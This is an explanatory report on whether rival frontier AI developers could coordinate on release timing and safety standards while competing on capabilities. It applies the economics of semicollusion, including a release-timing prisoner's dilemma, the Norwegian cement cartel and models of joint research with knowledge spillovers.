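# Coordination among frontier AI developers on release timing and safety standards while they race on capabilities

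## What rival AI developers could agree on, and what they would still compete on

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell access to these models to businesses and the public, and each spends heavily to stay ahead of the others. In the autumn of 2026, some of their leaders also began asking for common limits on the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on developers in democratic countries to establish common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, also proposed shared safety standards in the company's 30 November post, *People must remain in control of the future*, while crediting commercial competition with driving progress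 and giving people choice.

AI developers can consistently want to coordinate on release timing and safety standards while competing on capabilities. Firms in many industries have agreed on one thing and competed on the rest. *Semicollusion* (Steen and Sørgard, 2009), a survey of the research, uses that word for situations in which firms collude on one or several choices and compete on others. The word describes a market outcome and does not imply that anyone broke the law.

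### Release dates, safety standards and the pace of development

Release restraint means that a developer delays a finished model, offers it to a limited group or cancels it. A safety standard is a test, threshold or safeguard that a model must meet before further training or release. Pacing means slowing the development of more capable models so that safety work can keep up. Rivals could agree on any one of these without agreeing on the others, although people tend to group all three together as a "slowdown" in public debate.

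Delaying a model's release is different from slowing development, and Anthropic reportedly did both. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that the company pushed back its release schedule for frontier models and delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic moved the start of pre-training from November to January and reassigned dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security teams, while continuing smaller-scale research. Anthropic made both delays alone, so neither counts as coordination.

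If several developers agreed only to postpone releases, they could keep training, and their internal capability (what their unreleased models can do, which rivals and users cannot observe directly) would increasingly exceed that of any model the public had seen. An agreement on pacing alone would still let a developer release whatever it had already built, tested or not.

A safety standard sets a condition for release but leaves the date open. A company that passes the test in a week may release in a week, so a standard gives developers a reason to get good at testing, which a common waiting period does not. The distinction is less clear when the standard governs training as well as release. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes a scheme in which developers would show that their safeguards suffice before they build more powerful systems.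 The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A developer that could not pass would have to stop there, so the standard would also limit the pace of development.

### What they would go on competing for

Developers would still compete first on capability, because customers follow it. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, an account of the prospectus Anthropic published before its November 2026 stock-market listing, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. That share must partly reflect how often Anthropic replaces its own products, but it still explains why release dates matter so much commercially, because a developer that holds back a new model has to keep selling an old one. No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google had led for long, and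 open models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the closed ones by only about four months on average.

Prices have fallen steeply. The same article cites an estimate by the research company Morningstar that the cost of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance dropped from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. A joint safety standard would not prevent either company from cutting prices again.

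Developers also compete for the people who build the models and the machines that run them. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many recruits chose his company for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. By his account, developers can compete on safety too. TechCentral.ie puts Anthropic's commitments to rent chips and servers since late 2025 at $417 billion or more, payable regardless of its sales. Some of that money goes to a direct rival, SpaceXAI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the prospectus on an agreement to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, over terms that run into 2029. Commitments this large make any delay expensive, because the rent is due whether or not there is a new model to sell.

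### The four combinations

Economists call any outcome in which firms hold prices above the competitive level collusion, whether the firms met to arrange it or only watched one another. The legal concept is narrower and depends on how the firms communicated. Steen and Sørgard start from the economic concept and classify cases by whether firms compete or collude on price, and whether they compete or collude on everything else. The table below adds AI examples to their scheme.

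| | Competition on price | Collusion on price |
|---|---|---|
| **Competition on non-price choices** | Full competition: each developer sets its own prices, tests and release dates. | Semicollusion: developers agree on a minimum price for access to their models and race to build the strongest one (hypothetical). |
| **Collusion on non-price choices** | Semicollusion: developers adopt a common safety threshold, as OpenAI proposed in November 2026, and go on undercutting each other. | Full collusion: one developer gives up competing and helps a rival to finish its model (hypothetical). |

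The idea of full collusion has some basis in OpenAI's charter. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the charter's promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Two companies that acted on such a promise would have little left to compete on, though other developers might still compete with both.

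It matters a good deal which choice the firms agree on. When they agree on price, each extra customer brings in more profit, and every firm has more reason to spend money on winning customers in some other way. Steen and Sørgard illustrate this with a formula that follows the economist Richard Schmalensee. Let N firms share a market of size S according to how much each spends on advertising. Let P − C be the margin between price and cost, and let e measure how strongly a firm's sales respond to its own advertising. Each firm then spends

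A = (1/N − 1/N²) × e × (P − C) × S.

With two firms and e = 1, each firm spends a quarter of the industry's total margin on advertising, which is half of its own share. If the two agree to double the margin, their advertising also doubles and uses up half of the gain. At e = 2, the extra advertising uses up the whole gain. Applied to computing power for stronger models instead of advertising, the formula suggests that a price agreement among AI developers would lead them to spend more on the capability race. The analogy is loose, because advertising in the formula only moves customers between firms, while a stronger model may be worth more to all customers.

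An agreement on something other than price does not shift competition to other areas in the way a price agreement does. The theoretical worry is instead that firms which cooperate on research may go on to cooperate on price. The survey finds that, in theory, semicollusion could bring gains or losses for consumers and society, but as of 2009 it identified only one empirical study that had tested the effect on welfare. None of the industries it covers closely resembles frontier AI.

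Most models of semicollusion are two-stage games. In the first stage, firms make choices they cannot easily reverse, such as how much capacity to build or how much research to do. In the second, they set prices, which they can change quickly. Economists solve the game backwards. They find the prices that would follow from each possible set of first-stage choices, then work out which choice each firm would make knowing how it would affect prices. For an AI developer, training runs and multi-year computing contracts belong in the first stage, and the price list belongs in the second.

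Steen and Sørgard add that collusion holds up better when a firm can see a rival deviate and respond quickly, which favours agreements on price because everyone can observe it. By the same reasoning, an AI release date should be the easiest of the three objects of agreement to police, since a general release is immediately public. A safety standard is harder because somebody has to inspect the tests, and the pace of development is the hardest because training goes on inside the company.

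### Why a delay that both want may not happen

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a finished model and can release it now or wait two months for more testing. The customers are worth 10 units of profit in total and will still be there in two months. If both companies release at the same time, each earns 5. If one releases first, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. Each release without the extra testing also risks a serious accident that would damage trust in both companies, at an expected cost of 2 units to each. The numbers are illustrative. A's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

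| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A releases now** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A earns 6 by releasing and 5 by waiting. If B releases, A earns 1 by releasing and nothing by waiting. So A releases no matter what it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and each earns 1 when both could have earned 5, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both releasing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company can do better by changing only its own choice. The companies would prefer that both wait, but that outcome is not an equilibrium.

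People inside the industry describe their position much as Axios did in its 2026 headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a letter saying that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow"; the blog thezvi reproduces part of it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and, as Anews reports, later cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the company's argument that shared standards keep cautious developers from falling behind.

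But OpenAI paused, and Anthropic postponed its training run. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, neither would have done so alone. Perhaps the companies feared an accident of their own more than the table shows, or perhaps caution attracts enough recruits and customers to offset part of the loss, as Amodei maintains. The true payoffs are unknown, and a company that wants common rules has an incentive to describe them as a prisoner's dilemma.

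A deposit can change one of these payoffs. Each developer leaves 2 units with a third party and loses them if it releases while the other is still waiting. If both release, the agreement lapses and both get their deposits back. Releasing first now earns 4 instead of 6, and the other payoffs stay the same. A developer that expects its rival to wait earns 5 by waiting and 4 by releasing first, so it waits. Joint delay is now an equilibrium and is self-enforcing once it begins.

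Even with a deposit, both developers releasing is still an equilibrium, because a developer that expects its rival to release gets 1 by releasing and nothing by waiting. Which outcome occurs depends on what each believes about the other. If p is the probability that the rival waits, waiting is worth 5p and releasing is worth 4p + (1 − p), so waiting is better when p is above one half. A deposit therefore helps only if each developer is confident enough that the other will wait, and if the third party can tell who moved first. It can tell who released a model first, but it might not be able to tell who started a secret training run first.

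### What the table leaves out

The payoffs count only the developers' profits. The same payoffs could apply to two sellers trying to maintain a cartel, with "charge a high price" in place of "wait" and "charge a low price" in place of "release now". Judging whether an agreement does any good therefore requires looking at how it affects people outside it.

A joint delay affects users through consumer surplus, which is what they would have been willing to pay for a product minus what they pay. Someone who would pay $50 a month for a new model and is charged $20 has a monthly surplus of $30. If the model it replaces gives her a surplus of $10, a two-month delay costs her $40, though no price has changed. A delay can also protect people who may never have used AI, such as a patient whose hospital would otherwise shut down after a cyberattack carried out with an unsafe model. That harm is an externality,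 a cost that falls on people outside the decision, and preventing it is the public benefit of waiting. A joint delay can leave the user worse off and the patient much better off, and nobody can tell from the developers' profits which effect is larger.

Spillovers are the effects of one firm's work that benefit or harm its rivals without payment. In the example, the accident losses that A's hasty release imposes on B are a harmful spillover. Rivals benefit when they copy a published safety technique or hire engineers who bring knowledge from a previous employer. A firm acting alone will tend to put too little into work whose benefits go largely to its rivals, which is one reason to do such work jointly.

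An AI agreement can be compared with a cement cartel or a research venture on four points: what the firms agreed on and whether they could verify it, what they still competed on and whether that competition became fiercer, what spilled over to rivals or the public, and who gained. The last point has to include the effect on companies that never joined. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" in remarks that Ya Libnan reprints. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of small custom models cannot. If he is right about the costs, a common standard could protect the public and still shelter the firms that wrote it from new competitors.

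## Cement producers that fixed prices and competed in capacity

From the 1920s until 1968, Norway's cement producers sold cement at an agreed domestic price, but each decided independently how much capacity to build. The cartel was legal, so its members described their arrangements in annual reports, and economists can study them in unusual detail. In *On the Workings of a Cartel* (2005; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006), Röller and Steen reconstructed the cartel's history and estimated who gained from it.

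Norway had four cement makers by the end of the First World War. A recession from 1920 left them with capacity for almost twice as much cement as the country bought, and a price war followed. The three southern firms set up a joint sales office in 1923 to end the price war. One of them bought another in 1927, and the northern producer joined the office a year later. The three remaining firms then sold all their Norwegian cement through it. Some accounts date the price cartel from 1927.

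### A quota for every tonne of capacity

The sales office decided how much cement to sell in Norway, and that determined the price. It then divided those sales among the firms in proportion to their capacity. The agreement did not limit capacity, and a firm could export whatever it made beyond its quota. The firms applied the quotas strictly. When one of them supplied 54,000 tonnes to a rival's Norwegian customers in 1964, the rival exported 54,000 tonnes more, and the two settled the difference with a payment based on export prices.

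Exports alone gave no reason to build, because the world price covered the running cost of a kiln but not the cost of installing it. The quota did give a reason. Suppose three equal firms sell 60% of their cement at home for 500 kroner a tonne and the rest abroad for 300. If one of them adds a tonne of capacity, its larger quota lets it move 0.4 tonnes from the export market to the home market. Each tonne it moves earns 200 kroner more, so it gains 80 kroner, at its rivals' expense. The firm will build even if the full cost of the new tonne is 380 kroner and the export price is only 300. The numbers are illustrative, but they follow the rule that Röller and Steen derive. Each firm builds until

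C = W + (1 − s) × (home sales / total output) × (P − W),

where C is the full cost of a tonne including the plant, W is the world price, P is the home price and s is the firm's share of capacity.

Government controls slowed the race to add capacity until the mid-1950s. Imported equipment was scarce after the Second World War, so firms needed permission to expand. Between 1955 and 1968, production rose by 150% while Norwegian consumption rose by 50%. In 1968 the firms exported 828,000 tonnes, about as much as the whole industry had produced in 1955.

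The surplus does not seem to have come from over-optimism about demand. In 1957 the largest producer forecast that Norway would consume 1.35 million tonnes of cement in 1967, and it consumed 1.358 million. Röller and Steen also doubt that the firms built spare capacity to deter new competitors, because producers elsewhere in Europe had the same motive and expanded much later.

Steen and Sørgard (1999), in *Semicollusion in the Norwegian cement market*, tested more directly whether the firms coordinated capacity as well as price. If they did, a growing home market would have absorbed cement that they otherwise exported, and exports would have fallen. If they instead raced to build capacity for larger quotas, a growing home market would have made every quota more valuable, so they would have built more and exports would have risen. The study used data for 1927 to 1982 on exports, costs and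 the world price, and measured the home market by Norway's gross national product.

*Semikartell*, Sørgard's Norwegian lecture notes on the study, gives the results by period. Up to 1955 the size of the home market had no significant effect on exports. From 1956 to 1967 exports rose with the size of the home market, as expected if producers were racing for quotas. This result held, with somewhat less statistical significance, when the study allowed for expansion that wartime and post-war controls might have delayed. After the producers merged in 1968 the effect should have turned negative, but the estimate was weakly positive or indistinguishable from zero, so the evidence that the race ended is weaker than the evidence that it began.

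According to an account quoted in Steen and Sørgard's survey, the producers negotiating the cartel in the early 1960s were unhappy that nobody coordinated expansion, and they soon began to see the attractions of a full merger. An agreement they signed in 1962 bound them until the end of 1968. That year they merged into a single company, Norcem, as Norway had no effective merger control to stop them. Norcem closed the surplus plant during the 1970s.

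### Who gained from the cartel

Outsiders rarely know what it costs a firm to produce one more tonne. Röller and Steen estimated this cost from the firms' decisions about building capacity, using the equation above, in which C was the only unknown because prices, quotas and exports were on record. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with an index of wages, fuel and materials (0.59 for year-to-year changes). They then estimated Norwegian demand and calculated what would have happened if the firms had merged earlier, or if each had chosen its output independently. The table gives the results in millions of kroner at 1985 prices.

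| Change from the cartel | Producers | Consumers | Norway as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| To competition, 1968 | −107 | +237 | +131 |
| To competition, 1955–68 | −669 | +1,468 | +799 |
| To monopoly, 1968 | +48 | −37 | +11 |
| To monopoly, 1955–68 | +189 | −285 | −96 |

Röller and Steen's conclusion that consumers benefited from the sharing rule and firms did not holds only in comparison with a monopoly. Once the capacity was built, the sales office could export any cement it didn't sell at home only at the low world price, so it sold more in Norway, and at a lower price, than a monopolist that built only the capacity it needed would have. Compared with competition, consumers lost heavily and the producers gained.

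By 1968 the losses on exports were so large that the merger left Norway slightly better off, even though cement buyers paid more. The gain from breaking up the cartel would have been about twelve times as large. These amounts depend on an estimate of demand that Röller and Steen based on only 28 years of data, so the ranking of the three outcomes is more reliable than the exact amounts.

German coal producers also competed in capacity in the 1920s, after forming a legal cartel in 1919. According to a 1932 description cited in Steen and Sørgard's survey, each member's production quota and votes in the cartel's assembly depended on its capacity, which experts measured periodically. Capacity eventually reached about 25% above the boom's peak output. The description doesn't estimate how much the firms would have built without the cartel, so it illustrates the incentive to add capacity but doesn't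 show how large the effect was.

### Why a higher margin leads to more spending

The advertising formula in the previous section comes from a contest in which firms divide a market according to how much effort each puts in. The survey writes each firm's profit as

profit = R × (own effort^e / sum of all firms' effort^e) − own effort − fixed cost,

where R is the margin multiplied by the size of the market, or everything there is to win. Effort can stand for advertising, kilns or research. As before, e measures how strongly a firm's sales respond to its own effort.

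With two firms and e = 1, each firm spends R/4, the level at which one more krone of spending wins exactly one more krone of margin. Each keeps R/4 before fixed cost. With e = 2, each spends R/2 and keeps nothing.

As the previous section showed, extra spending then uses up half or all of the gain from a price agreement, but it never leaves the firms worse off than before the agreement. The model produces a loss only if it includes something that restrained the firms while they still competed on price.

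### How colluding firms can end up poorer

Fershtman and Gandal (1994), in *Disadvantageous semicollusion*, model two firms that first build capacity and then sell identical products. Customers buy 1 − p units at price p. Each unit of capacity costs γ, which is less than one quarter, and production costs nothing.

If the firms compete at both stages, each builds (1 − γ)/3 and earns (1 − γ)²/9. If they collude on price after building, they charge the monopoly price of 1/2 and split the revenue of 1/4 in proportion to capacity. The contest formula then applies with R = 1/4 and e = 1, so each firm spends 1/16 on capacity and earns 1/16. The two cases compare as follows when γ is 0.1.

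| | Competition on price and capacity | Collusion on price only |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total sales | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Total capacity | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| Total revenue | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Total spending on capacity | 0.06 | 0.125 |
| Profit of each firm | 0.09 | 0.0625 |

Collusion hardly raises revenue, because the higher price drives customers away, but it more than doubles spending on capacity. A competing firm limits its capacity because extra output lowers the price it receives. When firms collude, the agreement fixes the price, so a firm that adds capacity takes sales from its rival without lowering the price. In this model, collusion leaves both the firms and their customers worse off whenever γ is below one quarter.

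The firms may still be unable to avoid colluding on prices. By the time they set prices, they have already paid for their capacity, and colluding is then always more profitable than competing. They would do better to promise in advance never to collude, but each knows that the other would later want to break the promise.

Fershtman and Gandal obtain a similar result when firms compete in research that lowers production costs. Firms that expect to collude on output always invest more in research than firms that expect to compete. Whether collusion lowers their profits depends on how quickly research becomes expensive, represented by the parameter λ. At λ = 1.2, where research costs rise slowly, collusion cuts each firm's profit by about 16%. At λ = 2, it raises profit by about 9%. The model assumes that no research leaks to rivals, and leaks can turn the loss into a gain.

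Steen and Sørgard's cement study adapts the capacity model to three equal firms that can also export. By Sørgard's account, the price cartel lowers the firms' profits in this model whenever they export. Norwegian producers exported over 40% of their output in the late 1960s, so by this reasoning they would have earned more by competing than by fixing prices.

Röller and Steen estimate the opposite, that competition would have cost the producers 107 million kroner in 1968 alone. Sørgard derives the condition from theory, while Röller and Steen use recorded prices, sales and exports, so their estimate should carry more weight. The Norwegian case is good evidence that an agreement on price can set off a race in capacity and waste part of the gain, but poor evidence that the firms ended up worse off than they would have been under competition.

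A study of Japanese export cartels by Dick (1992), which the survey summarises, suggests how firms can keep more of the gain. All the cartels set minimum prices. Four of the 12 industries performed well, and three of those four also restricted capacity. The sample is small, but it fits the idea that a price agreement is most profitable when firms also limit the other ways they compete.

### Does the race need a quota rule?

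Norwegian cement and German coal producers both had written rules that tied sales to capacity, but AI developers have no such rule. *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets* (Fershtman and Muller, 1986) shows that firms can race to invest without one. In its model, firms repeatedly bargain over prices and market shares, and each firm's bargaining power depends on its capital, which can be plant, reputation or technical skill. A firm with more capital would do better if talks failed, so it can demand more in the negotiations. Firms therefore keep competing to invest even while they agree on prices.

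Fershtman and Muller also explain why firms might leave investment out of the agreement. A firm can change its price as soon as a price agreement collapses, but if it has held back investment under an agreement that collapses, it may be too small to compete and need years to catch up. They prove that price collusion can last indefinitely alongside the investment race, with no firm wanting to break it first. The proof assumes that every firm notices a breach immediately, which is much easier when prices are published than when discounts are secret. Whether the race leads to excessive investment depends on how the benefits of collusion change as each firm's capital grows.

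### Research during price-fixing cartels

Capacity is only a rough stand-in for what AI developers compete in. Kang (2025), in *Price-Fixing Cartels and Firm Innovation*, looked at research directly, using all 461 non-financial cartel cases, involving 1,818 firms, that came to light in the United States from 1975 to 2016. Kang used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each colluding firm's patenting with the change at non-colluding firms in a neighbouring market, which removes trends common to both groups.

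While they colluded, firms filed 28% more patents overall and 20% more of the highest quality, and they patented in 16% more technology classes. Publicly listed firms also spent 16% more on research. After the cartels broke up, patenting returned to its earlier level. The increases were largest in fast-growing industries where firms already patented a lot. AI resembles these industries at least in its fast growth.

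Kang also tried to separate how much of the increase came from extra money and how much from managers' expectations of future profits. Competitors outside a cartel can also charge more, so they receive extra money without any assurance that competition will stay weak. From their behaviour, Kang infers that extra money explains at least a quarter of the increase and expected profits up to three quarters.

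The comparison cannot rule out some other change that affected only the colluding firms, such as a new technology that made both collusion and research attractive. Firms choose whether to join a cartel, and the data include only cartels that the authorities discovered. The results fit the contest formula, in which firms put in more effort when margins are higher, but they don't establish that the firms were fighting over market shares. The firms may instead have taken on longer projects because they had more money and less fear of price cuts. Patent counts also don't measure whether customers gained enough from new products to make up for the higher prices they paid.

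Steen and Sørgard's survey reports a similar pattern in Europe. Among firms that the European Commission fined for price fixing in cases from 1983 to 2004, research spending rose during the cartel years, a result the original researchers had not expected.

### What happens if AI developers leave capability open

The earlier formula suggests that a minimum price for access to models would intensify the capability race, because each customer would bring in more profit and developers would still win customers through capability.

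A joint delay of releases has a less certain effect. If prices fall mainly because new models replace old ones, a delay could keep margins up for a while. Training would continue, and developers would compete for customers with the models they released at the end of the delay. Each would therefore have a reason to build the strongest model it could in the meantime, and the public might see a larger jump in capability on the agreed date than from separate releases. If margins stayed the same, developers would have no reason under the formula to spend more.

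A safety standard could even weaken the race, depending on what it costs. A test that costs the same however many customers a model has is a fixed cost, so in the formula it does not change a developer's effort unless it drives the developer out of the market. If it drove out one of three equal developers, with e = 1, each of the other two would raise its spending from 22% of R to 25%, but total spending would fall from 67% of R to 50%. A safeguard that added to the cost of serving every customer would reduce the margin, and so the reward for winning customers.

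The results for the public could differ from those in cement. Norway exported the cement from its surplus kilns at a loss. Extra spending on AI capability may give users better models, but may also bring dangerous capabilities sooner. A price floor could therefore leave developers with little extra profit while increasing the risk to the public.

The way developers divided a limit among themselves would also affect their incentive to build. If they restricted each company's training runs to a fixed proportion of the computing power it already owned, or allocated votes in a joint body on that basis, each developer would have the same reason as the German coal producers to build more before the next count. A limit that was the same for every developer, regardless of how much computing power it owned, would not reward building more.

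## Joint research and development when knowledge leaks to rivals

Norway's cement producers agreed on price and competed in capacity, whereas firms in high-technology industries often plan research together and then compete for customers. Japanese chip makers did this in the Very Large-Scale Integration programme, and American ones in SEMATECH, a consortium for improving semiconductor manufacturing. Rivals can also use an agreement on research to do less of it than they would have done separately.

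Which of these happens depends largely on how much of each firm's knowledge leaks to its rivals. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) presents the standard model of this.

### Two firms whose research leaks

Two firms sell identical products. Each first chooses how much research to do (x₁ and x₂) and then how much to produce. With some simplification of the notation, the model has three equations:

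price = a − total output

unit cost of firm 1 = c − x₁ − βx₂

research cost of firm 1 = γx₁²/2

The number β is the spillover. At β = 0 a firm learns nothing from its rival, and at β = 1 it benefits from the rival's research as much as from its own. The square in the last equation means that each extra unit of research costs more than the one before, and γ sets how steeply the cost rises.

The solution starts with output. When each firm chooses its own output and takes the other's as given, firm 1 produces

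q₁ = [(a − c) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3.

Each unit of firm 1's research lowers firm 1's cost by 1, which leads it to produce 2/3 of a unit more. The same research lowers firm 2's cost by β, which makes firm 2 compete more aggressively and reduces firm 1's output by β/3. Firm 1's output therefore rises by (2 − β)/3. By the same arithmetic, firm 2's output changes by (2β − 1)/3, so the research hurts firm 2 if β is below one half and helps it if β is above one half.

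In this model the margin on each unit equals the firm's output, so firm 1 earns q₁² − γx₁²/2. If it competes in research, it keeps adding research until one more unit costs as much as it brings in, which means 2q₁(2 − β)/3 = γx₁. The firms are identical, so both end up doing

x = (a − c)(2 − β) / [4.5γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

Now let the firms choose research jointly but still compete on output. They share no more knowledge than before, so β stays the same. The difference is that each unit of research must now also count what it does to the rival's profit, 2q₂(2β − 1)/3. Adding this to the firm's own gain turns 2 − β into 1 + β, and each firm does

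x = (a − c)(1 + β) / [4.5γ − (1 + β)²].

The second expression is larger than the first exactly when 1 + β exceeds 2 − β, which means β is above one half. In that case, an agreement leads the firms to do more research, because they now take into account the benefits to each other that they ignored when acting separately. When β is below one half, each firm's research mostly takes business from the other, so they agree to do less of it.

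### The same agreement with little and with much leakage

Take a = 20, c = 10 and γ = 2. The table compares a spillover of 0.1 with one of 0.9.

| | β = 0.1, firms compete | β = 0.1, firms coordinate research | β = 0.9, firms compete | β = 0.9, firms coordinate research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research per firm | 2.75 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 3.53 |
| Unit cost | 6.98 | 8.45 | 6.98 | 3.30 |
| Price | 11.32 | 12.30 | 11.32 | 8.87 |
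| Profit per firm | 11.3 | 12.8 | 16.3 | 18.6 |
| Consumer surplus | 37.7 | 29.7 | 37.7 | 62.0 |
| Profits plus consumer surplus | 60.3 | 55.3 | 70.3 | 99.1 |

When little knowledge leaks to rivals, coordination cuts research almost in half. The firms gain by spending less on laboratories, while their customers pay more. When much knowledge leaks, coordination more than doubles research, and both the firms and their customers gain. Because the firms profit from coordinating in either case, their enthusiasm for a joint research programme is not evidence that it will help users.

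The competing firms reach the same price at both spillovers only because the chosen values, 0.1 and 0.9, are equally far from one half. They earn more at β = 0.9 because they reach that price with less research of their own.

A firm can gain by breaking either agreement, doing more research than agreed at β = 0.1 and less at β = 0.9. At β = 0.1, a firm that does 3.13 units of research while its rival keeps to the agreed 1.41 earns 14.6, and the rival earns 9.5. At β = 0.9, a firm that does 1.81 units while its rival does the agreed 3.53 earns 21.1, and the rival earns 13.7. To detect cheating, partners would have to look for hidden research at β = 0.1 and for a shortfall in the agreed research at β = 0.9. The model assumes that firms keep their word, so it doesn't address this problem.

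Firms that pool their research results still need to commit to a level of research effort. *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) compares ventures whose members share everything they learn. If the members choose their research effort separately, technology improves less and prices are higher than without the venture. If they also coordinate their effort, the venture gives the highest total of profits and consumer surplus when firms compete by choosing output, and in most cases when they compete by choosing prices.

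The example gives much the same result. Suppose the firms at β = 0.1 begin to share all their research, so that β becomes 1, but each still decides alone how much to do. Research per firm falls from 2.75 to 1.43, and unit cost rises slightly, to 7.14, even though each firm can now use all of its rival's work. If they also coordinate how much research to do, each does 4 units and unit cost falls to 2. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, add that firms earn higher profits when they both share and coordinate than when they do only one, though they question whether a single venture for the whole industry is the best arrangement.

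Firms that coordinate their research can still do too little of it. Suzumura (1992), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in an Oligopoly with Spillovers*, extended the comparison to more than two firms. With large enough spillovers, both competing and cooperating firms fell short even of the amount a government would choose if it could set research but not intervene in the product market. This is because firms consider only their own profits, whether separately or jointly, while part of the benefit of research goes to buyers.

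### What happens if the firms agree on output as well

Partners in research could also agree on how much to sell. In the example at β = 0.9, two firms that coordinate both choices do 4.33 units of research each, the most of any case so far, because they keep more of the benefit. But they also limit output, and the price is 10.89. Each firm earns 22.8 instead of 18.6, while consumer surplus falls from 62.0 to 41.5.

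That is still slightly more than the 37.7 that users get from full competition. In their summary for large spillovers, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin rank the output of full collusion last, but this ranking depends on the cost of research. Under a condition in one of their footnotes, it holds at β = 0.9 only if γ is above about 2.2. When research is cheaper than that, the fall in production costs raises output more than the firms' collusion reduces it.

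Full collusion does not have this advantage when little knowledge leaks. At β = 0.1, it produces a price of 14.11 and a consumer surplus of 17.4. The original article stated that full collusion still brought research closest to the social optimum when spillovers were small. An erratum published under the same title, *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1990), reversed this, stating that full competition comes closest. The example agrees with the correction, since the socially optimal amount of research is 3.94 units per firm, compared with 2.75 under competition, 1.62 under full collusion and 1.41 under coordinated research.

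### Coordinated output with competing research

In the reverse arrangement, firms collude in the product market but compete in research, much as the cement cartel's members competed in building kilns. Fershtman and Gandal's model of this arrangement assumed that no research leaks to rivals. Brod and Shivakumar (1999), in *Advantageous Semi‐Collusion*, added leakage and differentiated products, and concluded that such a cartel can make producers and consumers both better off or both worse off.

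Brod and Shivakumar (1999), in *Supplemental Materials for Andrew C. Brod and Ram Shivakumar, “Advantageous Semi-Collusion”*, calculate how output and profit under the cartel differ from those under competition. Their results depend on β and on s, which measures how easily customers will replace one product with the other, from 0 (the products do not compete) to 1 (they are identical). In this model, users gain whenever output rises. Four of their cases cover every combination of winners and losers.

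| Substitutability (s) | Spillover (β) | Change in output | Change in profit | Who gains from the cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | +6.5% | +16.9% | Firms and users |
| 0.4 | 0 | −7.4% | −4.2% | Neither |
| 0.6 | 0 | +3.5% | −81.4% | Users only |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | −7.1% | +30.2% | Firms only |

The cartel gives more output to the firm with the lower cost, so each firm has a strong reason to outspend the other on research. If nothing leaks and the products are fairly similar, this spending uses up most of the profit, although users still benefit from the lower costs. With moderate leakage, each firm also benefits from its rival's research, and firms and users can both gain. When nearly everything leaks, outspending the rival brings little advantage, so the cost reductions are too small to make up for the cartel's limits on sales.

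Zhao (2011), in *Advantageous Semi-Collusion Revisited*, argued that Brod and Shivakumar had miscalculated and that their main propositions do not hold. The appendix to Zhao (2015), *Product competition and R&D investment under spillovers*, identifies an extra factor of 1 + s in one term of their cartel formula, which understates the cartel's research and output. Their formula for profit under competition also subtracts too much for research. Even the correct formula gives no valid solution when the products are very close substitutes. If nothing leaks, it gives a negative amount of research once s exceeds about 0.84.

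Zhao's correction changes fewer of the results than the note suggests. All four cases in the table come out the same with the corrected formulas, so it is still true that both sides can gain or both can lose. Brod and Shivakumar's first proposition, that the cartel always does more research than competing firms, still holds wherever the corrected formulas have a meaningful solution. But the claim that it holds for all products is wrong, and so is the published map of which combinations of s and β benefit whom. Kang's finding that price-fixing firms filed more patents is consistent with the narrower proposition.

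The conclusion that both sides can gain also assumes two equally capable firms. *Collusion with Asymmetric R&D* (Mukherjee, 2004) models a market where only the technology leader does research. If the two firms cooperate on output, the leader serves the whole market and pays the other firm what it would have earned by competing. Mukherjee solves the model for no leakage and for complete leakage, and cooperation raises industry profit in both cases. Users always lose from cooperation when nothing leaks, and they gain under complete leakage only if research is cheap.

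### Comparing all four arrangements

In a 2015 article, Zhao compares full competition, coordinated research, coordinated output and full collusion within one model. Zhao argues that firms learn more from each other's discoveries when their products are similar, and more still when they also use similar technologies. The model therefore makes the spillover depend on both, with β = s^θ, where s is product similarity and a lower θ means more similar technologies. With s = 0.5, the spillover is 0.71 at θ = 0.5 and 0.35 at θ = 1.5.

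When technologies are similar (θ below 1), full collusion produces the most research, followed by coordinated research, coordinated output and competition. Profits follow the same order. When technologies are further apart, coordinating research can reduce how much of it firms do, as in the original model. Above a θ of about 1.12, firms earn more by coordinating output than by coordinating research.

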